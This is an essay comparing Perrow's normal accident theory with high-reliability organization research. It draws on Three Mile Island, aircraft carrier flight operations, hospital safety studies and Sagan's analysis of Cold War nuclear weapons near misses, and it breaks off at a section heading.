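# Normal Accidents versus High-Reliability Organizations

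## Perrow's case that some accidents cannot be prevented

In the 1980s American social scientists developed two rival accounts of accidents in dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999). He argued that certain systems, including nuclear power plants, will sometimes have serious accidents however well people run them. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, and the organizational theorist Karl Weick, studied organizations that had run hazardous technology for years with almost no serious failures. They concluded that good practices and the right culture can keep such accidents very rare, a view now called high-reliability theory. Haavik (2021) observes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that the two camps look at the same type of system but disagree about its long-run prospects.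 The disagreement affects whether society can keep all its risky technologies and insist on good management, or must give some of them up, as Perrow's theory implies.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory grew out of one accident, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. He wrote a paper on the organizational side of the accident for the presidential commission that investigated it. He had mostly studied power within organizations, but quickly decided that something other than power explained this accident, as he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012).

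The plant had two water circuits. High-pressure water in the primary circuit carried heat from the reactor core to a secondary circuit, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. According to Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a long summary of Perrow's book for a university course, perhaps a cup of water leaked through a seal in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. The leak probably caused a false signal, and two pumps in the secondary circuit stopped. The turbine shut down, and heat began to build up in the primary circuit.

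Emergency pumps started as designed, but the pipes they fed were blocked because a maintenance crew had closed two valves two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. The control panel had a light for each valve, but a repair tag hung over one of the lights, and nobody noticed the problem for eight minutes.

Meanwhile the pressure in the primary circuit rose. After about four seconds a relief valve opened to relieve it, and a few seconds later the reactor shut itself down, which stopped the chain reaction but not the heat from radioactive decay. By the thirteenth second the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the panel indicated that the valve was shut, because the light was wired to the closing signal and not to the valve itself. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and 32,000 gallons of radioactive coolant ran out through it.

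High-pressure injection pumps had come on to push cold water into the reactor, but the operators made things worse by cutting them back to about half. They were worried about the pressurizer, a tank half full of steam that cushions the primary circuit against shocks. If it fills with water, or "goes solid", a pressure wave can break pipes, so standard procedure was to prevent that. The operators could see the water level in the pressurizer rising. They could also see that pressure in the core was low, which made no sense alongside the rising level, and they had no instrument that measured the water level in the core. They believed that the relief valve was shut and the core was covered, so they acted to keep the pressurizer from filling.

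Over half the core melted. Perrow credits a newcomer to the control room with the insight that saved the rest, about two hours into the accident. At about ten hours, hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded, producing about half the pressure the containment building could withstand.

Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, blamed the operators, and the presidential commission mostly agreed. Perrow disagreed. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) he called such mistakes "retrospective errors", decisions that become errors only once the outcome is known. He had good evidence. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same valve failure and made the same choice, but their reactor was at nine percent power and was not damaged. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then proposed warning other plants to leave the injection pumps running. The company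 did not act on his memo for months, partly because some of its experts feared that the advice would make the pressurizer go solid. It sent out the new instructions after Three Mile Island, but they proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the experts moved back towards the old ones. Specialists with time to think could not settle the right response, so it is hard to call the operators' choice stupid.

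### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow drew two general properties from this story. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily see or understand. At Three Mile Island, a leaking seal, two closed valves, a stuck valve and a misleading light were unrelated in the design, and the plant could have coped with any one of them alone. Parts can also interact simply because they are close together. Perrow describes a tanker on the Mississippi, the Dauntless Colocotronis, that scraped a sunken wreck. The crew felt only a slight jar, but the wreck tore a gash where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, turned to vapor and exploded.

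Perrow calls interactions linear when they follow one another in a planned and visible order. The steps in a fighter-plane factory are linear even though the factory is intricate, so complexity in Perrow's sense has little to do with size or sophistication. Most interactions in any system are linear. Piccard offers a rough illustration in which an accident-prone system might have 90 percent linear interactions and a safer one 99 percent.

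Tight coupling means that a system has little slack, so one failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow lists the signs: processes that cannot wait, steps that must come in a fixed order, only one way to reach the result, and no spare supplies, equipment or people beyond what the designers put in. The steam generators in the Babcock & Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in designs from other firms.

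Perrow plotted technologies on a chart with these two properties as its axes. He put nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions and military early warning in the corner for complex and tightly coupled systems. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so its failure is easy to understand but can't be contained once it starts. Assembly lines are linear and loosely coupled. Universities are complex and loosely coupled. Their many unplanned interactions do little harm, since a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

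### Why trying harder would not be enough

Few engineers would deny Perrow's premise that any part of a system can fail, including its procedures and operators. Backups and alarms handle nearly all single failures, but combinations of failures are harder to handle. When Perrow wrote, nuclear operators trained on accidents that the designers had anticipated, generally with one main cause. He thought there was a good reason for this limit, because no course could cover the nearly endless possible combinations. Operators who meet a new combination will therefore mistake it for the most similar problem they know. One supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that every decision had been based on "something we knew about".

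A wrong guess would be tolerable in a loosely coupled system, because people could stop, look around and guess again. Tight coupling leaves no time for this, and the first failure sets off others before anyone understands it.

Perrow argues that more safety equipment cannot prevent every accident, because each new device can itself fail and affect its neighbors. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced common-cause failures (single events that disable a component and its backups) to complexity that engineers had added, often to prevent such failures. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, an advisory committee insisted on zirconium plates as a safety measure. The coolant tore one loose, it blocked the flow, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow classes Fermi as an ordinary component failure, so the case shows only that safety devices can cause accidents. The political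 scientist Scott Sagan later took up the larger question of whether redundancy does more harm than good overall, using nuclear weapons as his case.

Perrow did not think that reorganizing a plant would help either. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment need the freedom to make decisions on the spot and depart from the manual, because only they have a chance of making sense of a strange interaction. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast, a local fix can cause damage elsewhere, and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Operators must therefore follow orders and procedures without argument. A plant that is both complex and tightly coupled needs local discretion and central control at the same time. Perrow reports going over this problem endlessly and writes that "we could not find a way to have both." He was also wary of the solution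 he expected managers to prefer, a highly centralized, authoritarian organization. The Berkeley researchers would later dispute that an organization could not have both, because they had watched crews shift between the two.

These steps make a strong case that training, quick reactions and added equipment all have limits, but they do not quite show that a serious accident is inevitable. Even if some combinations of small failures will slip through, that conclusion also requires knowing how often small failures coincide and how long the plants will run, and the argument includes neither figure.

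### What Perrow did not claim, and what he advised

The word "normal" misleads many readers. Perrow meant that such accidents, which he also called system accidents, result from the system's design, whether or not they are common. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. He did not think most accidents were system accidents. US nuclear plants at the time filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described accidents, which he defined as events whose damage reaches beyond a single part or unit, and that 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 system accidents a year, very few of them dangerous to anybody.

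In 1981 Perrow expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near misses at American plants within five years. In 1984, by his own later account, he anticipated a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. But Perrow holds that neither was a normal accident, since in both cases managers had failed to take safety seriously, so his theory does not explain the accidents that fulfilled his forecast.

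Perrow bases his policy advice on a second chart, which compares a technology's potential for catastrophe, from accidents of any kind, with the cost of doing without it. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which have high potential for catastrophe and a low cost of doing without them. He would restrict some marine transport and DNA research, where the benefits are larger or the alternatives more expensive. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and highways. Perrow does not reject a technology just because it is complex and tightly coupled. Chemical plants are in the same corner of the first chart as nuclear plants, though he does not rate them extremely high on either property.

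Perrow also saw redesign as an option. In an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he notes that most systems that start out complex and tightly coupled become less so over time, and concedes that nuclear plants might too. Air traffic control did so through separation rules and narrow routes. In 2012 he still wanted existing nuclear plants closed because he thought nobody could break them up into independent modules.

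### How well the theory stands up

Perrow himself identified one of the main weaknesses in his scheme. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) reprints a footnote in which he concedes that he may have placed industries on the chart partly by their accident records. Someone might infer from air traffic control's few accidents that it must be loosely coupled, then look for slack in the system. "There is no way to avoid this possible circularity," he wrote, since he had built the scheme from the same cases. His remedy was to test it on new systems with stricter measures. Leveson and colleagues, who are engineers and management scholars, think several of the placements are wrong.

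Even with better measures, some systems may not stay in one category. In *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, Roberto (2008) reports that Scott Snook had difficulty classifying the 1994 operation in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook could not decide whether the operation was tightly or loosely coupled, and concluded that it had moved between the two.

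Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, made a broader attack in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its loose definitions leave it unclear which ones, and that it is of little use for policy. Perrow agrees on the first point. His encyclopedia entry says that the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were all avoidable and were not system accidents. He attributes avoidable accidents to pressure to keep production going, investigations that protect the powerful, and firms that pass the cost of risk on to the public. He also welcomes Sagan's addition of group interests to the theory. Hopkins also objects to that kind of addition, arguing that bringing in interests and power replaces the theory instead of extending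 it. This seems right, because an accident caused by managers cutting corners can happen without interactive complexity, though complexity may make it worse.

Hopkins later challenged the theory's founding example in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), and Perrow's own writings partly support him. In 2012 Perrow defined a normal accident as one that happens although everyone tries very hard to be safe. Yet the encyclopedia entry says that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island "did not appear to have tried very hard". The relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants and once before in Unit 2. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts twelve earlier shutdowns of the reactor over problems with the same water supply. Perrow answers that an accident would eventually have happened even with greater effort. That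 may be true, but the March 1979 accident cannot show it, because the company does not appear to have made that effort.

Frederick Wolf came closest to the independent test that Perrow had asked for. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (Wolf, 2001) turned the theory's concepts into measures and tested them statistically within one family of plants, so Wolf did not have to rank whole industries by impression. A companion paper, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), covers 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf treated the resources available to a refinery as a factor in how tightly coupled it was, and measured reliability by accidental releases of hazardous substances. Resources and releases were related at a significance level of .01, meaning that a link this strong would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if resources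 made no difference. Perrow had already praised the research in his 1999 edition. He was struck by a remark from Wolf's collaborator Eli Berniker that the largest and most complex refineries in the sample were also the oldest, at about 70 years, and had become complex through successive modifications over a longer period than any worker could remember.

The refinery results support Perrow's view that a lack of slack is associated with accidents, but they do little to test his central claim that some accidents cannot be prevented. A count of releases combines ordinary leaks with the rare accident that nobody could have foreseen, and a difference in accident rates cannot show that any accident was inevitable. Wolf also suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the chemistry of the process. Where budget decisions are the cause, a company can loosen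 the coupling by spending more.

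## The high-reliability case: organizations that almost never fail

Perrow began with an accident. In the mid-1980s La Porte, Rochlin and Roberts instead looked for organizations that worked at full demand and, on Perrow's account, should have had serious accidents but had almost none. They called these high-reliability organizations. Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them.

The group first chose to study the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric in California, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson. They later added the same company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, as Bourrier recounts in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011). They mainly watched people work and talked to them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*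 that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little value because both require the researcher to already know the basics of what is going on. The team followed the two carriers under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea.

### The safety record

La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini set out the record in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). Air traffic controllers had handled aircraft over 75 million times a year for five years without a midair collision between planes under positive radar control, meaning planes they were tracking and directing. During one six-month deployment, carrier crews had no deck accidents in over 16,000 arrested landings, in which a hook on the plane catches a cable on the deck. Aircraft touched one another about once in 7,000 moves on the crowded deck.

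Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, put a typical carrier deployment of six to eight months at 8,000 to 10,000 landings, an unusually high figure. Before each landing, crews must set four arresting engines to suit the weight and speed of the incoming plane. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the plane's hook, and one that is too light can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. In April 1987 the Enterprise took its 250,000th arrested landing, or about a million settings, with no record of a setting error that cost an aircraft. Experienced personnel thought that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years. From this the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million. The estimate relies on memory, and the Navy did not document errors that someone corrected in time, so it can't show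 how often crews came close to an accident.

The air traffic figures are also weaker evidence against Perrow than they seem. Five years at 75 million handlings a year makes 375 million handlings without a collision. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, a common statistical rule puts its highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, which here is one collision in 125 million handlings. The risk to any one flight would be tiny, but at 75 million handlings a year there could still be a collision about every 20 months. Perrow expected serious accidents to be rare, so five years without a collision cannot refute him.

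### Authority on the flight deck

One senior officer compared an aircraft carrier to San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, where planes take off and land at the same time and live bombs lie around. The officer described the crew as 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an airplane up close. Almost the entire crew is replaced about every forty months.

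Rochlin and colleagues found that during flight operations on a carrier, any sailor on the deck, down to the lowest rank, had the authority and the duty to stop operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. They had expected officers to follow the carrier's steep formal chain of command by the book. Officers might later review or even criticize a sailor's decision to stop, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often publicly congratulated those who were right. Officers from different units settled most of the next day's flight plan by arguing with one another, and appealed to higher authority only when they got stuck. Roberts describes a general pattern in which decisions follow rank in routine work, but in emergencies or when the tempo rises, they pass to the people with the most expertise.

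This was the Berkeley group's answer to Perrow's dilemma over central control and local discretion. The carrier crews had both because they moved between them. That doesn't explain why dozens of people making decisions on the spot don't get in each other's way. In 1987 Weick proposed that people who share assumptions about what matters and how to respond will make decisions that fit together, even when nobody is directing them. On this view, the central control comes earlier, when the organization trains its members and teaches them its culture. According to a US health agency's summary of the article, AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), Weick also wanted organizations to match the complexity of their technology with more complexity on the human side, through better communication and appropriate delegation.

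The carriers had several ways to pass on such a culture despite the turnover. Long-serving chief petty officers moved between similar ships, and lessons spread as "sea stories". Training never stopped, even on deployment. A typical lieutenant commander was trying to master his present job, train his juniors and learn about his next job at once. Rochlin and colleagues thought the turnover even helped, because newcomers questioned routines that a settled crew might have stopped thinking about.

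Leveson and colleagues point out that the deck crew has less freedom than it seems to. A sailor can only stop a landing, which sends the plane around again through nearly empty air. That decision is almost always safe and requires no knowledge of the wider system. Breaking off a landing is riskier at busy airports, where pilots who did so have come too close to planes taking off on another runway. The operators at Three Mile Island had no obviously safe choice either, and their shared assumption about the pressurizer misled them. A common culture makes local decisions consistent, but in a new situation those decisions can all be wrong.

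### Five habits

In 1999, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld shifted attention from the structure of these organizations to the way people in them think. They described five habits that together produce what they called collective mindfulness, alertness to detail and the ability to act on it.

The first habit is preoccupation with failure. People treat every lapse and near miss as a sign of the health of the whole system, and they distrust long periods of success. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the paper, describes a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded all aircraft. The second habit is reluctance to simplify, which means not settling for the first convenient explanation. Staff at Diablo Canyon remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail,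 according to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout adapted from a later book by Weick and Sutcliffe.

Sensitivity to operations means keeping an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Up to a dozen people in different parts of a carrier may listen in while crews set the arresting gear. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words until something departs from the usual pattern, and then they react almost instantly. Commitment to resilience is the capacity to contain and recover from surprises that nobody prevented. In an emergency, most officers on the carriers could take over several other jobs. The fifth habit appeared in the paper as "underspecification of structures", and Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it deference to expertise. It means that a decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, as it did on the flight deck when the tempo rose.

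Weick and his coauthors thought that these habits reduce the dangers Perrow described. Alert people understand more of a complex system, and if they are willing to interrupt it, they also make it less tightly coupled. This challenges Perrow, who treated both properties mainly as facts about the technology. But the argument depends on operators having time to interrupt the process and a safe way to do so, and in Perrow's worst cases they have neither.

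### Trials without errors

Most organizations learn by trial and error. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that this was also the best way to manage risk. The Berkeley group disagreed, at least for organizations in which one failure could kill many people or destroy an entire industry. Such organizations fear that "the first error will be the last trial", a phrase Roberts repeats from Rochlin's work. La Porte and Consolini wrote that they seek "trials without errors". Their people still learn from small mistakes, but they have to find out what to change before a disaster happens.

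Carrier crews did this by building up slowly. Before a deployment they spent many weeks handling individual aircraft, then practiced with more and more at once. To save money, the Navy shortened this period by two weeks on one ship, so the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding ocean exercise. They got through it, but the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher.

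The method depends on errors that somebody had to make. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written procedures "the book of historical errors", and they predicted that the Soviet navy, which was new to large carriers, would probably lose lives while it learned. By the 1980s American crews had decades of experience, including the painful change from propeller planes to jets. An organization with a new technology has no such record, so it is unclear how it could reach the same standard without first having some of the accidents it wants to avoid.

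The Berkeley researchers acknowledged that these organizations operated under special conditions. Staff knew nearly everything about the technical side of their work, although no single person on a carrier knew all of it. Technical processes were stable. Leaders and staff agreed that both safety and performance mattered, and the organizations had enough money for constant training and spare capacity. Outsiders watched them closely and would criticize any decline almost at once. Bourrier stresses this last condition because the original definition required that society demand operation without failures. The Berkeley group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organization.

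These conditions narrow the dispute with Perrow considerably. If the people running a system know almost everything technical about it, the system may not be very complex in his sense.

### The engineers' objections

Leveson and colleagues doubt that the practices explain the safety record at all. High-reliability researchers picked organizations because they had succeeded, then looked for what they had in common. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether organizations that failed had the same habits. Roberts accepts that most research in the field still selects cases this way. Bourrier replies that the choice was deliberate, because the group wanted to describe how such places work, not test a large sample. That is a fair defense of the fieldwork, but it does not support the claim that other organizations can become as safe by copying the habits.

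While the Enterprise's flight deck was compiling its fine record, the carrier ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought that a difficult exercise that combined two usually separate ones might be partly to blame. They also mention that the navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck, and that Roberts thought the bridge would benefit from the deck's freedom to speak up. One grounding proves little about either explanation, but it is a reminder that the group studied flight operations, not whole ships.

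Leveson and colleagues also argue that the organizations were never a good test of Perrow's theory, because most of the systems they ran were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. They write that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers, and they kept planes far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Rochlin and colleagues, of the Berkeley team, had already remarked that controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of the system, citing the rule that keeps planes five miles apart. Perrow thought that such rules had made air traffic control safer, so the two sides hardly disagree on this example.

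Carriers also had slack, at least in peacetime, when the Berkeley group studied them. Crews could delay, divert or cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. They have much less of that freedom in war. Paradies (2025), who writes about accident investigation, describes a recent US carrier deployment in which a plane and a tug went overboard as the ship turned to avoid a missile, another plane was lost when a badly maintained arresting cable failed, and the ship collided with a merchant vessel near the Suez Canal. Accidents caused by poor maintenance and poor seamanship are not normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but they suggest that the carriers' record depended partly on conditions that combat removes.

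The engineers find similar mistakes in Perrow's work. He classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled, though spacecraft designers favor conservative, loosely coupled designs. He also gives an entire industry one position on his chart, though two plants that make the same product may differ greatly. The engineers conclude that risk depends on the particular design, and that they can often choose a less complex or less tightly coupled one, usually with some loss of efficiency.

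Their most basic objection is that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during descent, they produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines too early. The designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact, and backup copies of either would not have helped. This objection counts more against the early Berkeley emphasis on redundancy than against the five habits, because one of those habits, reluctance to simplify, is supposed to lead people to look for this kind of oversight.

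Not every organization can put safety first, either. On a peacetime carrier, launching and landing planes safely is most of the job. NASA had deadlines to meet, and before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia it gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the completion date for the International Space Station. The only organization that Leveson and colleagues think clearly gave safety total priority is the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which had gone 45 years without losing a submarine through a failure of hull integrity. Its narrow purpose seldom conflicts with anything else the Navy wants.

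### What happened when hospitals copied the practices

Hospitals provide the closest thing to an experiment, because many tried to adopt the five habits. Interest grew after the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, its report on medical errors, in 1999. Chassin and Loeb (2013) wrote in *High-Reliability Health Care* that no hospital had achieved consistent excellence throughout. Both worked for the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and promoted the approach.

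*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) found only 11 studies from 2016 to 2025 that met its criteria. It concluded that high-reliability practices are associated with better patient safety, but it did not grade the quality of the studies, and those with stronger designs had less impressive results.

The best results come from Lyren and colleagues (2017), who followed 32 American children's hospitals for three years. Serious safety events fell by 32 percent, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days, and eight of nine common kinds of hospital-acquired harm also declined. But the hospitals' network also required them to adopt specific best-practice checklists for preventing infections and other harms. The checklists may explain more of the improvement than any change in how people thought about failure.

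Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, looked more directly at the practices in 25 hospitals from the same network. Each hospital rated itself on leadership, safety culture and process improvement, and the researchers compared these ratings with the hospital's total for eight kinds of harm. Of the overall score and its three component scores, only safety culture had a significant link with harm. Each extra point for safety culture went with 37 percent lower odds of being in a worse quarter of the hospitals for harm. With four tests on 25 hospitals, one positive result could easily be chance. A sample this small could also miss a real effect of the other scores.

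Two studies of hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs show why the outcomes are hard to interpret. Sculli and colleagues (2022) followed one hospital through three years of training. Reports of non-serious events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, reports of potentially serious events fell from 104 to 42, and reports of serious events did not change significantly. Sawyer and colleagues (2025) compared 18 facilities that adopted the practices early with 121 others. Staff at the early adopters gave somewhat better ratings for teamwork, fair treatment and openness about errors, and they reported more safety events. However, adverse events rose slightly at the early adopters while falling at the other facilities, and serious safety events did not differ between the two groups.

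The rise in reported adverse events at the veterans' hospitals may reflect greater honesty rather than more harm. Weick and his coauthors had cited Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their nurses felt free to admit them. But neither study found a clear improvement in serious events, which are harder to overlook or hide. The evidence that the culture changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the change protected patients.

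The high-reliability researchers Myers and Sutcliffe respond in *High reliability organising in healthcare* that most hospitals have adopted the practices only superficially. They say hospitals send individuals, often from one department or profession, on courses that teach the vocabulary, but leave the wider system unchanged. They cite research by Rotteau and colleagues at a Canadian hospital, where nurses had taken up the program more than other staff had. One participant told the researchers, "We definitely don't have a reluctance to simplify". Deference to expertise, which requires senior people to give up some authority, had improved much less than the habits of watching for trouble.

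Their diagnosis is plausible, and it fits the Berkeley researchers' own caution. Bourrier reports that they had not set out to give recommendations, and that Rochlin would have preferred "reliability-seeking" because the established label sounds like a standard that an organization can reach and then keep. But if every disappointing result counts as a case of shallow adoption, no hospital study could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would need to measure how deeply a hospital had adopted the practices before they looked at how many patients came to harm. Randall and colleagues used a survey to try to measure this, though they acknowledge that nobody had validated it and that hospitals probably rated themselves too highly.

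## Sagan's test of both theories on US nuclear weapons

Perrow and the Berkeley group each drew their conclusions from the cases that had prompted their work. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on a case that neither side had studied in depth. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used formerly classified archives to examine how the US military had handled its nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Outsiders had mostly judged the arsenal by the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion or accidental war, but the archives also recorded close calls.

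### Four pairs of predictions

Sagan worked out what each theory would predict inside such an organization, then looked for it. *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie's paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reproduces all seven pairs of Sagan's predictions. They cover four broad points.

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' priorities | Leaders put safety first. | Safety competes with other goals. |
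| Redundancy | Backups make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage people to take risks. |
| Local authority, culture and training | People near the danger can act quickly, and a shared culture and constant practice keep their decisions sound. | Tight coupling also requires central control, and nobody can train for an accident that nobody has imagined. |
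| Learning | Organizations learn from trial and error, helped by simulation. | Blame, faulty reports and rewritten history get in the way of learning. |

High-reliability theory gave clear reason to expect US nuclear command to be safe. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had ample money, strict discipline and constant drills, and everyone in it knew what a mistake could do. Sagan later called the United States a "tough test" of his own pessimistic approach in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. The American military was highly professional and under firm civilian control, so any safety problems there would probably be worse in other countries. But Perrow's theory gave equally clear reason to expect accidents, because the arsenal was interactively complex and its designers had deliberately made it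 tightly coupled so that it could retaliate within minutes.

The accidents that mattered most had never happened, so Sagan studied the causes of near misses and the military's response to them rather than comparing accident rates. He also used a later nuclear alert, in October 1973, to check whether the lessons had lasted (Purcell 1999, reviewing *The Limits of Safety*).

### Three incidents in October 1962

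SAC went on high alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had ten long-range missiles in place for tests. SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of them, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody in charge had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the nine warheads and mistake the launch for an attack. Either decision might have been safe without the other, so their combination is close to what Perrow meant by an unplanned interaction.

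At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers seriously breached the safety rules by rigging their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own authority. This gave them the power to start a nuclear war, which is far more dangerous than a sailor's authority to stop a landing on a carrier's flight deck. When investigators examined the incident after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

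On 28 October, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, received word that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The mistake was discovered only when no explosion followed. A radar operator had put a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba into the system, and the officers in the control room had taken it for a real attack.

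These incidents ended harmlessly, but good safeguards contributed little to that. At Vandenberg, the outcome depended on how the Soviet Union interpreted the launch. The Tampa warning was disproved by waiting to see whether a bomb exploded. Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of the three incidents and repeated its accident-prone operations during the 1973 alert.

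### The bomber over Thule

Sagan's best-known case concerns redundancy. In the late 1950s the United States began building large radars to detect Soviet missiles, including one at Thule in Greenland. If the link to Thule went dead, Strategic Air Command would not know whether the line had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the base.

According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, every link between SAC headquarters and NORAD failed at once on the night of 24 November 1961, cutting SAC off from all three of its missile-warning radar sites. The seemingly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. SAC learned that there had been no attack by contacting a bomber flying near Thule.

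NORAD put sensors at Thule that would report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted certainty and a source of warning under its own control, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check whether the base was still there. These bombers were also part of the force that SAC kept in the air ready for war, so they carried thermonuclear weapons.

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on one of these bombers, which was carrying four nuclear bombs, and it crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the next day.

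Sagan argues that if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the base, it could have broken the radar link, set off the sensors and cut off contact with the bomber at the same moment. SAC would then have had three apparently separate signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by an accident to the aircraft meant to rule out a false alarm. Sagan found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had considered this possibility. Even after the crash, SAC planned to send armed bombers over Thule again in future crises.

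The case shows that a backup can create a new route to the disaster it is meant to prevent, but not that the flights did more harm than good. A bomber near Thule had settled a false alarm in 1961, while in 1968 there would have been a false sign of attack only if a nuclear explosion had occurred, and none did. SAC could also have had most of the benefit with an unarmed plane, which suggests that the problem was combining two missions more than having a backup.

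### The arithmetic of redundancy

Backups can add less safety than expected when they share a cause of failure. If three sensors each miss 1 attack in 100 and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same attack is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000,000. But if a shared cause, such as a failure at a common relay station, disables all three 1 time in 1,000, the chance of missing an attack rises to about 1 in 1,000. A fourth sensor that depended on the same station would hardly reduce that chance.

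Extra sensors also produce extra false alarms. If each sensor gives a false alarm 1 time in 100 and any one of them can raise the alert, the chance of a false alert is about 3 in 100 with three sensors (1 − 0.99³) and about 4 in 100 with four. The designers could require two of the three sensors to agree, which would cut the chance of a false alert to about 3 in 10,000. But two failures would then be enough to miss an attack, and the chance of a miss would rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 3 in 10,000, even if the failures had no shared cause. The rule for combining the signals therefore determines how much redundancy protects against missed attacks and how much against false alarms.

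People are harder to model than sensors because they change their behavior when they know a backup exists. Sagan developed this point in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. Besides common-cause failure, he warned of shirking, where each person relies on somebody else to do the job, and overcompensation, where people who feel safer take more risks.

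He gives an example of shirking in *On the Brink*, a review in *The American Scholar*. In August 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Everyone assumed that someone else had checked what was under the bomber's wings, so the missiles spent more than 24 hours on runways without their special guards. The pilots didn't know what they were carrying and would not have followed the right procedures in an emergency.

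How often such effects outweigh the benefits of a backup is a separate question. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security force, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn adds interview evidence that extra guards had caused problems at some American nuclear plants. But he points out, as Sagan acknowledges, that the argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards could still make a plant much more secure.

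### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

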